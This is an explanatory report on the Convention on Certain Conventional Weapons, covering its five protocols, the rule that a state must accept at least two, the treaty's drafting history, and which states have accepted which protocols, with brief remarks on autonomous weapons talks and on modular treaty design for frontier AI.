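# Optional acceptance of protocols under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

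## The convention and its five protocols

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a law-of-war treaty that bans or restricts the use of particular weapons, either because they wound soldiers more cruelly than any military purpose requires or because they strike civilians and soldiers alike. "Conventional" distinguishes these weapons from nuclear, chemical and biological ones, which other treaties cover. A United Nations conference in Geneva adopted the Convention on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list that the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) updated in March 2025, shows 128 parties, meaning states bound by the Convention. The president of the treaty's latest review conference gave the same number in November 2026 and said the parties include all five permanent members of the Security Council, according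 to *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

The convention itself contains almost no rules about weapons. The rules are in five annexed agreements called protocols, each about one kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. A state must accept at least two protocols to join the convention.

### The general part

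The text the conference adopted, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), has eleven articles before the protocols. Most of them set out when the rules apply, how a state joins or leaves, and how the parties amend the text or add to it. Article 6 comes closest to a military duty that every party shares, but it requires only that parties make the Convention and the protocols they have accepted known in their countries, in particular by teaching them to their armed forces. Sandoz (2010), in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an introduction for the UN's online library of international law, described the general part as technical support for the protocols and noted that it does not itself prohibit or restrict any specific weapon.

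A state that declines a protocol is still bound by older principles that apply to every weapon. Its forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they may not cause more injury than is needed to put an enemy out of action. The drafters restated these principles in the preamble, and under Article 2 nothing in the treaty reduces a state's other obligations in war. But the principles seldom settle an argument about a particular weapon. Sandoz recounts how a group of doctors proposed measurable criteria for "superfluous injury", such as permanent disability or near-certain death in the field. States never endorsed the criteria internationally, and no recognised authority exists to apply them. A protocol addresses this problem by setting specific rules for a particular type of weapon.

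The 1980 text covered wars between states and certain wars of national liberation. In 2001 the parties amended it to cover civil wars too, but the amendment binds only those that accept it separately. UNODA counts 90 that have done so.

### What each protocol requires

Protocol I, on non-detectable fragments, is a single sentence prohibiting the use of any weapon whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. It bans these weapons because surgeons cannot easily treat such wounds. Sandoz considers the protocol of minor importance because armies rarely use such projectiles.

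Protocol II, on mines and booby-traps, exists in two versions, both dealing with weapons used on land. The original, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1980, ICRC database), covers mines that block beaches and river crossings but not anti-ship mines. Under this version, parties may not lay mines indiscriminately and must take precautions to protect civilians. They may scatter mines from aircraft or artillery only if the mines later destroy or disable themselves, or if the force delivers them precisely and records where they fell. Sandoz considers this design weak because allowing some uses also left making and selling the mines lawful, and outsiders could hardly check afterwards how an army had used them.

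The parties tightened the rules on 3 May 1996. The amended text, which ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005) reprints, is far more specific:

- An anti-personnel mine must give an ordinary detector a signal at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron.
- Outside a fenced, marked and guarded area, with a narrow exception for some mines that fire in one direction, no more than one mine in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Scattered anti-personnel mines must always meet this standard.
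- Parties must clear or secure their minefields without delay once active hostilities end, and must provide for punishing people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the rules.
- The rules apply in civil wars too.

A state accepting the amended version could postpone complying with some of its technical standards for up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force, which UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* dates to 3 December 1998. The parties did not agree on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The 1980 version stayed in force for the few parties that never accepted the amended one, so two states can both be parties to "Protocol II" and have different obligations to each other.

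Protocol III concerns incendiary weapons, munitions designed primarily to set fire to things or to burn people. Parties may not attack civilians with them, and may not use air-delivered ones against a military target inside a concentration of civilians, such as a town or a refugee column. They may use ground-launched ones against such a target only if it is clearly separated from the civilians and they take all feasible precautions. Smoke shells and flares, which may start fires only incidentally, fall outside the definition because they are not "primarily designed" to do so.

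Protocol IV, adopted on 13 October 1995, forbids parties to use laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. It does not cover blindness that a range-finder or other legitimate laser causes as a side effect, though parties must take feasible precautions against it. Doswald-Beck, who worked in the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that the committee proposed outlawing blinding as a method of warfare altogether, but several governments that were willing to ban blinding lasers would not go that far. Sandoz calls the protocol a rare and perhaps unique case of a ban that came before any use in war, though Doswald-Beck reports that a Chinese company was at an arms fair in the spring of 1995 marketing a portable laser for injuring soldiers' eyes.

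Protocol V, adopted on 28 November 2003, deals with explosive remnants of war, the shells and bomblets that failed to explode or that an army left behind. It does not ban any weapon. After the fighting, whoever controls the territory must mark and clear the remnants, and a force that fired the munitions but no longer holds the ground must help "where feasible". The main duties apply only to remnants that date from after the protocol took effect for the state where they lie. For older remnants, affected states have a right to seek help, and parties able to help must do so "as necessary and feasible". Measures to make munitions more reliable are voluntary.

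### The vocabulary of joining

A government that signs a treaty shows that it supports the text and may join, but it is not yet obliged to follow the rules. A signatory formally confirms that it will be bound by ratifying the treaty, often after its parliament has approved. A state that did not sign can join by accession, which has the same legal effect in one step. The Convention was open for signature for twelve months from 10 April 1981. UNODA lists fifty signatories, four of which (Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam) have not ratified it.

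The UN Secretary-General is the Convention's depositary, who keeps its records, receives formal documents and informs other states of them. A state joins by sending the depositary its instrument of ratification or accession and notifying its consent to be bound by particular protocols, so parties can be bound by different protocols. Each protocol enters into force separately, six months after twenty states have accepted it. For a state that accepts it later, it takes effect six months after that state's notice. A party may accept more protocols at any time. It may also withdraw from one (denunciation) on a year's notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the year is up, the protocol continues to bind it at least until the conflict ends.

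A state that declines Protocol III has no obligations under it. A state can instead accept the protocol with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. For instance, it may announce that it will not apply one paragraph in certain circumstances. The Convention has no article on reservations.

Governments adopt the text of a protocol by consensus before each decides whether to accept it. Consensus means that no state formally objects, so any single state can block a text. Allowing a protocol's adoption does not commit a government to anything further, and a government can negotiate a protocol for years and never accept it.

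### Why the drafters used an umbrella

The separate protocols came out of a negotiation in which the participants could agree on only a few weapons. Mathews (2001), in *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, traces that negotiation back to a diplomatic conference on the law of war held in Geneva from 1974 to 1977. At the first session, seven states, including Sweden, Mexico and Egypt, proposed banning or restricting incendiary weapons, anti-personnel mines, fragmentation weapons, flechettes (small darts) and certain small-calibre bullets. The large military powers on both sides of the Cold War opposed limits on high-technology weapons or wanted to negotiate them elsewhere. Decisions on weapons required consensus, although the conference could settle other business by a two-thirds vote.

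Some of the experts advising the conference wanted total bans. Others thought restrictions on use were the most anyone could get, and the Red Cross committee agreed with them. Jean Pictet, its vice-president, said in 1976 that "relatively minor results which meet with general agreements are far better" than impressive projects that would prove worthless in practice. The conference ended without agreement on specific weapons and passed the matter to the United Nations, where governments submitted twelve proposals to the first preparatory meeting in 1978.

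Mathews writes that once it was clear that the treaty would cover only a few kinds of weapon, the negotiators agreed on an "umbrella" treaty, made up of a general agreement and a protocol for each weapon. States could add protocols as technology changed. Three protocols were ready by October 1980. The result badly disappointed those who had sought complete bans on incendiary weapons, anti-personnel mines and booby-traps, a ban on a range of fragmentation weapons, and rules on fuel-air explosives and small-calibre bullets. The treaty did not cover the last two.

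This history explains why the weapons rules come in separate annexes. Letting states choose among them was a further decision, since the drafters could have required every party to accept all the annexes.

As hoped, the parties later added protocols on lasers and explosive remnants, and a sixth may follow. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with other campaigners, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input. In November 2026 the parties settled for less, giving a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend, among other things, whether it should become a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

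### Breadth and depth

Pictet was weighing how many states would accept a rule against how much it would require of them. Breadth is how many states a rule binds, and which ones, while depth is how far the rule changes what a state would have done anyway.

Suppose the residents of a block of flats want rules about noise. All of them will sign a rule against drumming after midnight, because nobody in the building drums then. That rule has breadth but no depth. A rule against any music after nine has more depth, because it would change many evenings, but less breadth. Perhaps half the residents would sign it, probably not including the trumpeter on the third floor, whose signature the neighbours most wanted. Depth also varies between signatories, since the nine o'clock rule changes nothing for a couple who go to bed at eight. If the residents can instead choose any two rules from a list of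 five, more of them will probably join, but the trumpeter may well choose the rules on bicycle storage and sorting rubbish.

Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. If Sandoz is right about how little armies use such weapons, the ban demands little of them. A complete ban on mines would have demanded much more of any army that relied on them. Breadth of participation therefore depends on which states join as well as how many, and the drafters recognised this in the preamble, which says that "militarily significant States" especially should join.

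Depth is much harder to measure than breadth, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the rule. Blinding lasers show the difficulty. On 1 September 1995, three weeks before the review conference opened, the US Department of Defense announced that it prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness", almost the same wording as the final protocol. Compared with that policy, the protocol required almost nothing new of the United States. But in January 1995 the American delegation had been alone in opposing any protocol on blinding lasers, and the US army was due to receive a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck attributes the change of policy largely to pressure from campaigners, the Red Cross and members of Congress during the negotiations. On her account, the prospect of a treaty helped to produce the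 US policy, so the protocol was a good deal deeper than a comparison of the two texts suggests.

A package treaty is one that a state must accept whole or not at all. A modular treaty, such as the Convention, divides its obligations into parts that states may accept separately. This choice may bring in governments that would have refused the whole package, but it may also let governments that would have accepted the package take only the easy parts. It could also change what negotiators are willing to write, since a state that dislikes a rule can stay out of it. What states gain and lose from this choice matters both for assessing the Convention's record and for designing a treaty with optional parts on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

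## The rule that a state must accept at least two protocols

Article 4(3) of the Convention makes consent to each protocol "optional for each State", provided that the state accepts "any two or more" of them when it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. The 1980 conference agreed on this minimum in its last week, when it also rewrote the clauses on entry into force and withdrawal. Its papers contain little explanation of why it chose this minimum.

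### Joining, adding and leaving

In 1980 there were three protocols, so a state had four possible selections: I and II, I and III, II and III, or all three. Any two of these selections overlap, so every pair of parties had accepted at least one protocol in common. The conference papers do not give this as a reason for setting the minimum at two. There are now five protocols and 26 possible selections, and a state that accepts I and III shares no protocol with one that accepts IV and V. The minimum is still two, so the share of protocols a state must accept has fallen from two thirds to two fifths. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would reduce it to a third.

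Under Article 4(4), a party can accept another protocol without ratifying the Convention again. The ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, a kit for governments considering membership, contains a one-page model declaration for this purpose, to be signed by the head of state, head of government or foreign minister. The ICRC encourages states to accept all the protocols, but its model puts them in square brackets so that a government can delete the ones it does not want.

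Under Article 4(5), a protocol that a state accepts becomes "an integral part of this Convention" for that state, so the Convention's general articles on when the rules apply and how to withdraw also cover that protocol. The drafters did not always allow for parties having accepted different protocols. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980) includes an agreed article requiring states to teach their armies the Convention "and its annexed Protocols". The delegates recorded an understanding that this duty extended only to the protocols a state had accepted, and the final article includes that limit.

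Under Article 5, the Convention needed twenty states to enter into force, and so did each protocol. In principle, the Convention could therefore have taken effect with no weapons rules in force. If twenty states had each accepted two of the three original protocols, the forty acceptances could have been split fourteen, thirteen and thirteen, leaving every protocol short of twenty. At least one protocol would have been certain to reach twenty acceptances only once twenty-nine states had joined.

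Poland deposited the twentieth instrument on 2 June 1983, according to the depositary's record in the United Nations Treaty Collection. All twenty states had accepted all three protocols, so the Convention and the protocols took effect together six months later.

Under Article 9, a party that leaves the Convention also leaves every protocol. Withdrawal from the Convention or from a single protocol takes effect after one year's notice. If the state is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting and any occupation are over, and until the final release and repatriation of the people protected by the law of war. The mines protocol, which has provisions for peacekeeping missions, also continues to apply until any such mission in the area has finished its work. A state remains responsible for anything it did before its withdrawal took effect, and the other parties' obligations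 do not change.

### How the conference arrived at two

The protocols were optional from the start. According to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980), the conference asked a working group in 1979 to write a convention with "optional protocols or clauses" attached. The group, under Antonio de Icaza of Mexico, did not finish that year, partly because nobody had begun drafting the general treaty before the conference opened. It met again from 16 September 1980 and had held ten formal and seven informal meetings by 3 October.

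By then the delegates had still not agreed on whether there should be a minimum. The working group's report covers the dispute in two sentences of paragraph 15. Several delegations proposed that each party should have to accept at least two protocols, and others found this unacceptable. The report names no country and gives no reasons. De Icaza explained that he had kept it brief to avoid complicating the negotiations. It is unclear whether the opponents wanted to let states join with one protocol or none, or wanted all three to be compulsory.

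The dispute ended six days later, on 9 October, when the group adopted a complete draft produced by informal consultations. The United Nations' *Rapport du Groupe de travail de la Conférence* (1980), the French version of the addendum to the group's report, contains the new condition that a state accept "deux au moins" (at least two). The addendum does not record who gave way or what they received in return. The same draft also settled the scope of the treaty, the procedure for reviewing it and the role of the great powers, all of which had been open on 3 October, so the minimum may well have been part of a larger trade.

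The gap in the record is unlikely to close. Roach, a US Navy lawyer who served on the American delegation, says in *Certain Conventional Weapons Convention* that the real bargaining took place in private discussions that nobody recorded. The plenary sessions have records, but the only records of the working groups are short reports by their chairmen. Roach also says that the United States entered the talks as a holding action and devoted the 1980 session to making sure it was the last. At least one major delegation therefore had a reason to settle quickly.

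The draft of 9 October was less flexible than the treaty the conference adopted a day later. Under the draft, the Convention, its protocols and any later protocols would all take effect six months after twenty states had deposited their instruments. Read literally, this would have brought a protocol into force no matter how few of the twenty had accepted it. The draft let a party denounce "the Convention and its protocols" or any later protocol. A state could therefore have declined one of the original three protocols when it joined, but once it had accepted one, it could have dropped it only by leaving the treaty altogether.

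Both provisions had changed by 10 October. The text in the United Nations' *Draft Convention* (1980) has the separate thresholds and separate exits of the final treaty. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Drafting Committee* (1980), the working group decided to send the committee the complete text on 9 October, and the committee held its final meeting the next day. The conference adopted the treaty that same day, so two of the features that make the Convention modular date from its last day or so of drafting. The report does not explain the changes.

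### Whether the great powers had to join first

The delegates also argued about which states had to ratify before the treaty could take effect. A threshold of twenty ratifications had wide support, but some delegations wanted the twenty to include the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States). They argued that the treaty would depend on the participation of militarily significant states, especially these five.

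Other delegations strongly objected to giving the five permanent members, or any other group of states, a special status in a treaty on the law of war. On 29 September the chairman proposed a compromise. The preamble would say it was especially desirable for the permanent members and "the militarily significant States" to join, but any twenty states could bring the Convention into force. The delegates did not accept this proposal, but the final text is close to it. It has the same twenty-state rule, and its preamble mentions militarily significant states but not the permanent members.

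The depositary's dates allow a rough estimate of the delay the stricter rule would have caused. China and the Soviet Union ratified in 1982, France in 1988, and the United Kingdom and the United States in February and March 1995. If the Convention had required ratification by all five, it could not have taken effect before 24 September 1995, almost twelve years after it actually did. The first review conference, which produced the protocol on blinding lasers, opened that same month. If each protocol had also required acceptance by all five, the date of US acceptance would have delayed Protocol III until July 2009.

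This estimate assumes that the five would have ratified on the same dates under either rule. They might have moved faster if the whole treaty had depended on them, but any one of them could then have delayed it for everyone else by doing nothing. The report records objections about equal status but none about the risk of delay.

### What the text leaves open

According to a note in the depositary's record, states may also meet the two-protocol minimum in Article 4(3) by accepting protocols adopted after 1980, which it lists as Protocol IV, the amended Protocol II and Protocol V. The treaty's wording supports the note, since the minimum refers to the protocols "annexed to this Convention" and Article 8 provides for annexing later ones.

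States have also joined the convention on this reading. The depositary's table shows eight parties with only one of the original three protocols: Bahrain, Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire, Monaco, Morocco, the Republic of Korea, Senegal and Türkiye. All eight joined after 1996, when the laser protocol and the amended mines protocol already existed, so they can have met the minimum only by accepting at least one later protocol.

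Monaco joined in August 1997, more than a year before the amended mines protocol took effect. If that was one of the two protocols it accepted, it met the minimum with a protocol that was not yet in force. Nothing in Article 4 prevents this. The twenty states whose ratifications brought the treaty into force had also accepted protocols that were not yet in force.

It is less clear whether the two versions of Protocol II count as one protocol or two. No state needs both because, according to the ICRC's kit, a state that is not a party to the original version can accept the amended one directly. The depositary's note lists the amended version as a separate protocol that can count towards the minimum. Taken literally, that would let a state meet the minimum by accepting only the two versions. Each version also has its own list of parties, and a party to the original becomes a party to the amended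 one only by expressly accepting it.

The opposing argument is that the two versions count as one protocol, because the 1996 text amends an existing protocol and covers the same kinds of weapon. The ICRC's kit follows this count when it refers to "the Convention's five Protocols". A state with only these two would have accepted rules only on mines, booby-traps and similar devices, which seems unlikely to be why the Convention requires two. I think this argument fits the rule's purpose better, but neither the note nor the kit deals with the case. Under Article 10, the Secretary-General keeps the treaty's records and informs states, but does not settle disputes about its meaning.

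The text is also unclear on whether a party may later drop below two protocols. Article 4(3) sets the condition "at the time of the deposit" and does not mention it again. Article 9 allows a party to denounce any protocol, with no exception for a party that has only two left. It also provides that leaving the Convention ends a state's acceptance of every protocol, but not that giving up protocols ends its membership of the Convention. The proposal in the working group's report was likewise a condition only for becoming a party.

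On a literal reading, a state could accept two protocols, wait until they bound it, give notice that same day that it was withdrawing from one, and be free of that protocol a year later unless it was at war. It could even withdraw from both and remain a party to the Convention, with almost no duties except to make the Convention known to its armed forces.

A government that objected could reply that states must interpret treaties in good faith and in the light of their purpose, and that a minimum which lapses after a year has little purpose. This argument has some force, but it conflicts with the plain words of two articles. The drafting history gives some support to each side. Under the exit clause of 9 October, a state that had joined with two of the original protocols could not have withdrawn from one and remained a party to the Convention, so the minimum would have applied for as long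 as it was a party. The redraft of 10 October removed that protection, and the papers contain no sign that anyone noticed the effect on the minimum. The depositary's record lists no withdrawal from the Convention or its first three protocols, so the question has never arisen in practice.

Article 4(3) also omits succession, by which a state inherits a treaty from its predecessor. It lists ratification, acceptance, approval and accession. Eight states that emerged from Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia became parties by succession. Both predecessors had accepted all three protocols, and all eight successors did the same, so nobody had to decide whether the minimum applied to the successors.

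### France and the United States

The first 28 states to join accepted all three protocols. France, the twenty-ninth, was the first to accept only two. It ratified on 4 March 1988 with Protocols I and II, and accepted Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, on 18 July 2002.

The depositary's record does not give France's reasons for waiting, but the declarations France made in 2002 may indicate them. It accepted the restrictions on attacks near civilians only in so far as they did not imply that air-delivered incendiary weapons were more likely than others to hit indiscriminately. It added that a military target could count as "clearly separated" from civilians if there was a physical barrier between them, even without distance. If France had the same doubts in 1988, it could have dealt with them by making the same declarations. The United Kingdom did much the same when it ratified in 1995,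 accepting all three protocols at once with an understanding about air delivery very close to the French one. Leaving the protocol out was therefore not the only way to handle this objection, though France may have needed the time for other reasons.

When the United States signed the Convention on 8 April 1982, it reserved the right "to exercise the option provided by article 4 (3)" on ratification. It did not ratify for almost thirteen years. In May 1994, President Clinton asked the Senate to approve the Convention with Protocols I and II only. His message included a report by Secretary of State Warren Christopher that explained the choice protocol by protocol.

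Christopher wrote that Protocol I "in no way constrains U.S. military options", because the United States had no weapons that injured with undetectable fragments and no interest in acquiring any. He described Protocol II as essentially a Western proposal that codified what American and other Western forces already did with mines. Protocol III's ban on air-delivered incendiary attacks inside concentrations of civilians, however, was a significant new restriction. Some officials thought that the United States might need such attacks to destroy chemical or biological weapons facilities without releasing their contents on people nearby. Christopher recommended that the government study the protocol further and in the meantime use its right under Article 4 to accept only the other two.

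By this account, the United States accepted the two protocols that would change its conduct least and put off the one that would change it most. Christopher had a reason to understate how much the two protocols would restrict the United States, since he was asking the Senate to approve them. But his description of Protocol I matches Sandoz's view that it has little practical importance. A state in this position could easily meet the minimum, because Protocol I counted as one of the two without requiring any change in the state's conduct.

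The administration also expected to gain from joining. Clinton wrote that as a party the United States could take the lead in negotiating improvements to the mines protocol, and a review conference was due within two years. Congress had twice urged ratification, in the defence authorisation acts for 1993 and 1994. If the United States had waited for the study of Protocol III, it would not have been a party by the time of the conference. It deposited its instrument on 24 March 1995, and the Convention and the two protocols it had accepted took effect for it on 24 September, just in time for the conference.

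The United States accepted Protocol III on 21 January 2009, almost fourteen years after it joined the Convention. Its reservation allowed it to use incendiary weapons against targets among civilians where it judged that they would do less harm than the alternatives. When the British government responded a year later, it noted that Washington had publicly defended the reservation by pointing to biological weapons facilities that only intense heat could safely destroy. This was essentially the concern that Christopher had raised in 1994. The option to accept only some of the protocols had let the United States join without resolving that concern, which it eventually addressed through a reservation it could have made in 1995.

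## Which states have accepted which protocols

About two thirds of the parties have accepted rules on all five subjects, and about five have accepted only the minimum of two protocols. The other 39, including Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, have left out one or two.

### Parties to each protocol

UNODA published the totals below in March 2025. The row for states that accepted either version of Protocol II comes from comparing the two lists of parties state by state.

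| Protocol | Subject | Adopted | Parties | Share of the 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Undetectable fragments | 1980 | 121 | 95% |
| II, original | Mines and booby-traps | 1980 | 96 | 75% |
| II, amended | Mines and booby-traps | 1996 | 107 | 84% |
| II, either version | Mines and booby-traps | | 119 | 93% |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 1980 | 117 | 91% |
| IV | Blinding lasers | 1995 | 111 | 87% |
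| V | Explosive remnants of war | 2003 | 99 | 77% |

The totals have probably changed little since then. Trinidad and Tobago, which joined in July 2024, was still the newest party in the depositary's record in May 2026, and the record's entries for the first three protocols add up to the same number of acceptances. The United Nations' *Final document* (2025), the report of a conference of Protocol V's parties, dates each acceptance of that protocol and lists none after Trinidad and Tobago's. These sources don't show whether any existing party has accepted the amended mines protocol or the laser protocol since March 2025.

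The lists differ on a few states. The conference report names only 98 parties to Protocol V because it omits Mauritius, although it records an annual report that Mauritius submitted under the protocol. The United Kingdom accepted Protocol V on 13 May 2024, but some lists still show it as outside the protocol. Some lists omit Iraq from Protocols I and III, but the depositary records that it accepted all three original protocols. UNODA's total for the laser protocol is one higher than the number of states it marks as having accepted it, and this discrepancy remains unresolved.

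### How many protocols each state has accepted

The distribution below is based on the acceptances listed for each state in UNODA's June 2024 edition, plus Trinidad and Tobago, which joined later. When it joined, the total for every protocol except the original mines protocol rose by one, so it almost certainly accepted protocols on all five subjects, including the amended version of the mines protocol. A state counts as accepting rules on mines if it has accepted either version of Protocol II.

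| Subjects accepted | Parties | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 84 | Nothing |
| Four | 19 | V (14 states), IV (3), II (2) |
| Three | 20 | IV and V (6), II and V (4), other pairs (10) |
| Two | 5 | III and two others |

The five states at the minimum did not all choose the same protocols:

- Monaco accepted Protocol I and the amended mines protocol.
- Morocco accepted both versions of the mines protocol and the laser protocol.
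- Burundi and Côte d'Ivoire each accepted the original mines protocol and Protocol V.
- Malawi appears to have accepted Protocol I and the original mines protocol. If the unexplained laser acceptance is Malawi's, it has accepted three and only four states are at the minimum.

Two other states, Cameroon and the Dominican Republic, have accepted none of the three original protocols of 1980. Both have accepted the amended mines protocol, the laser protocol and Protocol V. Cameroon joined in December 2006 and accepted Protocol V exactly four years later, so it must have met the minimum of two protocols with the amended mines protocol and the laser protocol.

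The parties have chosen only 15 of the 26 possible combinations of protocols. No state has left out only Protocol I or only Protocol III. Of the 119 states that have accepted a protocol on mines, 84 have accepted both versions, 23 only the amended one, and 12, including Mexico, Cuba and Uzbekistan, only the weaker 1980 version. Cuba and Lesotho are the only states that have accepted protocols on all five subjects but only the 1980 version on mines.

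The 44 states that have not accepted protocols on all five subjects have 74 gaps between them: 29 for Protocol V, 18 for the laser protocol, 11 for incendiary weapons, nine for mines and seven for undetectable fragments. The two newest subjects make up nearly two thirds of the gaps. Most of the states without Protocol V are older members that never came back to accept it, since 20 of the 29 joined the convention before it existed. By contrast, only two of the 18 states without the laser protocol, Benin and Laos, joined before its adoption in October 1995. Three more (Jordan, Togo and Uganda) joined within two months of its adoption and may have prepared their papers earlier, but the other 13 could easily have included it.

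### Gaps that matter militarily

The table lists some of the states whose choices matter most because they have large armed forces or are in regions with conflict.

| State | Accepted | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | I, II (both versions), IV | III, V |
| Türkiye | I, II (amended), IV | III, V |
| South Korea | I, II (amended), V | III, IV |
| Japan | I, II (both versions), III, IV | V |
| Saudi Arabia | I, III, IV, V | II |
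| United Arab Emirates | I, III, V | II, IV |
| Singapore | I, III, IV | II, V |
| Morocco | II (both versions), IV | I, III, V |

The largest military powers have fewer gaps in their acceptances. The United States, Russia, China and India have each accepted all five protocols, including both versions of the mines protocol, and so have Pakistan and Ukraine. India accepted Protocol V in 2005, Russia in 2008 and China in 2010. The United States accepted Protocols III, IV and V on 21 January 2009. When Britain accepted Protocol V in 2024, all five permanent members of the Security Council had accepted every protocol.

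This is a better result than the American selection of 1995 suggested, but counting acceptances does not show how far states have qualified them. The United States counts as a full party to Protocol III, yet sixteen governments objected that its reservation was incompatible with the protocol's purpose. States have qualified the laser protocol much less. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* reproduces declarations by seventeen parties, and sixteen of them apply the protocol more widely than its text requires, for example in peacetime or in civil wars. The exception is an American statement about how to judge a commander's decisions.

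The most serious gaps in coverage come from states that never joined. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 67 are not parties, including Iran, North Korea, Syria, Libya, Yemen, Myanmar, Ethiopia and Indonesia. Four of the 67 signed but never ratified. One of these is Egypt, which helped start the negotiations and signed on the day the convention opened for signature.

The total of 128 includes two parties that are not UN members, the Holy See and the State of Palestine. The United States does not recognise Palestine as a state. In March 2018 it announced that it would not consider itself in a treaty relationship with Palestine under Protocol V, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War*.

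### Refusal, delay and neglect

A government may leave out a protocol because it objects to the rules, has not yet found time for the paperwork or lacks the means to carry out the duties. Governments seldom give their reasons. The Convention does not require them to, and the declarations states make on joining deal almost entirely with the protocols they are accepting.

Israel's declarations cover how to judge commanders, the use of plastic in weapon parts and the recording of minefields. Türkiye's reservation concerns a 1977 treaty on the law of war and the kinds of conflict to which Türkiye will apply the Convention. Neither government mentions incendiary weapons or explosive remnants, and Japan and South Korea made no declaration when they joined. Only the United States invoked the option in Article 4(3), and in its statement on signing it gave no reason more specific than "humanitarian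 and military requirements". Christopher's 1994 report to the Senate remains the fullest public explanation of why a state left out a protocol.

States sometimes accept protocols they have criticized. When China signed in 1981, it complained that the mines protocol did not sufficiently restrict an aggressor or protect a victim's right to defend itself. It also said that the incendiary protocol did not protect soldiers and that the treaty had no means of checking violations. It accepted all three protocols the next year. The Holy See called the amended rules on mines "insufficient and inadequate" as it joined, but it also accepted all the protocols. Both wanted stricter rules, so they lost nothing by accepting weak ones, whereas a state that finds a rule too strict has a reason to decline the protocol.

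States often accept a new protocol after joining the Convention, but they almost never go back to accept one they passed over when they joined. The depositary records only two states, France and the United States, that joined without one of the original protocols and accepted it later. About eighty of the 99 parties to Protocol V accepted it after they had joined the Convention.

South Korea joined in 2001 without Protocols III and IV, and accepted Protocol V in January 2008. Israel joined in 1995 with Protocols I and II, and later accepted the amended mines protocol and the laser protocol. Both governments therefore reviewed their position after joining and again left out Protocol III. That looks more like a decision than an oversight, though officials may have considered only one protocol at a time. Having hostile neighbours outside the treaty does not fully explain the omission, because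 South Korea has accepted limits on its own mines even though North Korea has accepted no protocol.

Israel, Japan, Morocco, Serbia, Sri Lanka and Türkiye have not joined Protocol V, but they evidently follow its work, since all six attended its November 2025 conference as observers. Türkiye could have accepted the protocol when it ratified the Convention in March 2005. Sri Lanka joined the Convention before 2005 but after Protocol V was adopted, and the other four joined before its adoption.

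Britain seems to have been late in accepting Protocol V rather than opposed to it. In November 2023, twenty years after the protocol's adoption, the UK Government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023) put the text before Parliament with a note that the country had not ratified it. Britain accepted it six months later. In its *Working Paper* (2025), the United Kingdom told the other parties that its operational policy had been in line with Protocol V "since its inception". A government has an interest in presenting its past conduct this way, but if the claim is true, Britain did not stay out because it disagreed with the rules, and accepting them changed little.

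A state may also see less need for Protocol II, which covers mines, if it has joined the Mine Ban Treaty, a separate agreement in force since 1999 that prohibits anti-personnel mines altogether. The nine parties without either version of Protocol II are Algeria, Antigua and Barbuda, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the State of Palestine and the United Arab Emirates. All nine joined the Convention in December 2007 or later, when the Mine Ban Treaty was already well established.

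The Mine Ban Treaty does not explain why at least three of these states, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have not accepted Protocol II, because they have not joined that treaty either. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) lists them among nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa that remain outside the ban. Of the other six, Egypt, Iran, Libya and Syria are also outside the Convention, so Israel and Morocco are the only two on the list that have accepted Protocol II. Algeria, Qatar and the State of Palestine are not on the list, so the ban may explain their choice, although Protocol II also covers anti-vehicle mines and booby-traps, which the ban does not.

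States sometimes leave out a protocol for reasons other than keeping a weapon, as Lebanon shows. By the end of 2024 it had nearly 16 square kilometres of land contaminated with landmines and almost five more with cluster munitions, according to Human Rights Watch, and mines and explosive remnants had killed at least 167 people there in ten years. Lebanon joined the Convention in 2017 without Protocol V, although the protocol would have given it a right to seek help with older remnants. Lebanon has not explained why, but one possible reason is that it would have had to clear any new remnants on its territory, a heavy commitment for a country in its position. Its government had long cited the security situation as an obstacle to joining the Mine Ban Treaty, but joined in May 2026 during an armed conflict.

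Lack of attention or staff probably explains more of the gaps among small states than a preference for light obligations does, though the evidence is indirect. Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire and Malawi accepted the 1980 rules on mines in 2012, 2016 and 2022, long after the stricter version had taken effect. Burundi and Côte d'Ivoire were probably not seeking the lightest obligations, since they left out Protocol I, which requires almost nothing, and accepted Protocol V, which requires parties to clear explosive remnants of war and report. Both were among the 60 of Protocol V's 99 parties that submitted annual reports in time for the 2025 conference. A state that has accepted the minimum number of protocols may therefore take its obligations more seriously than one that has accepted them all.

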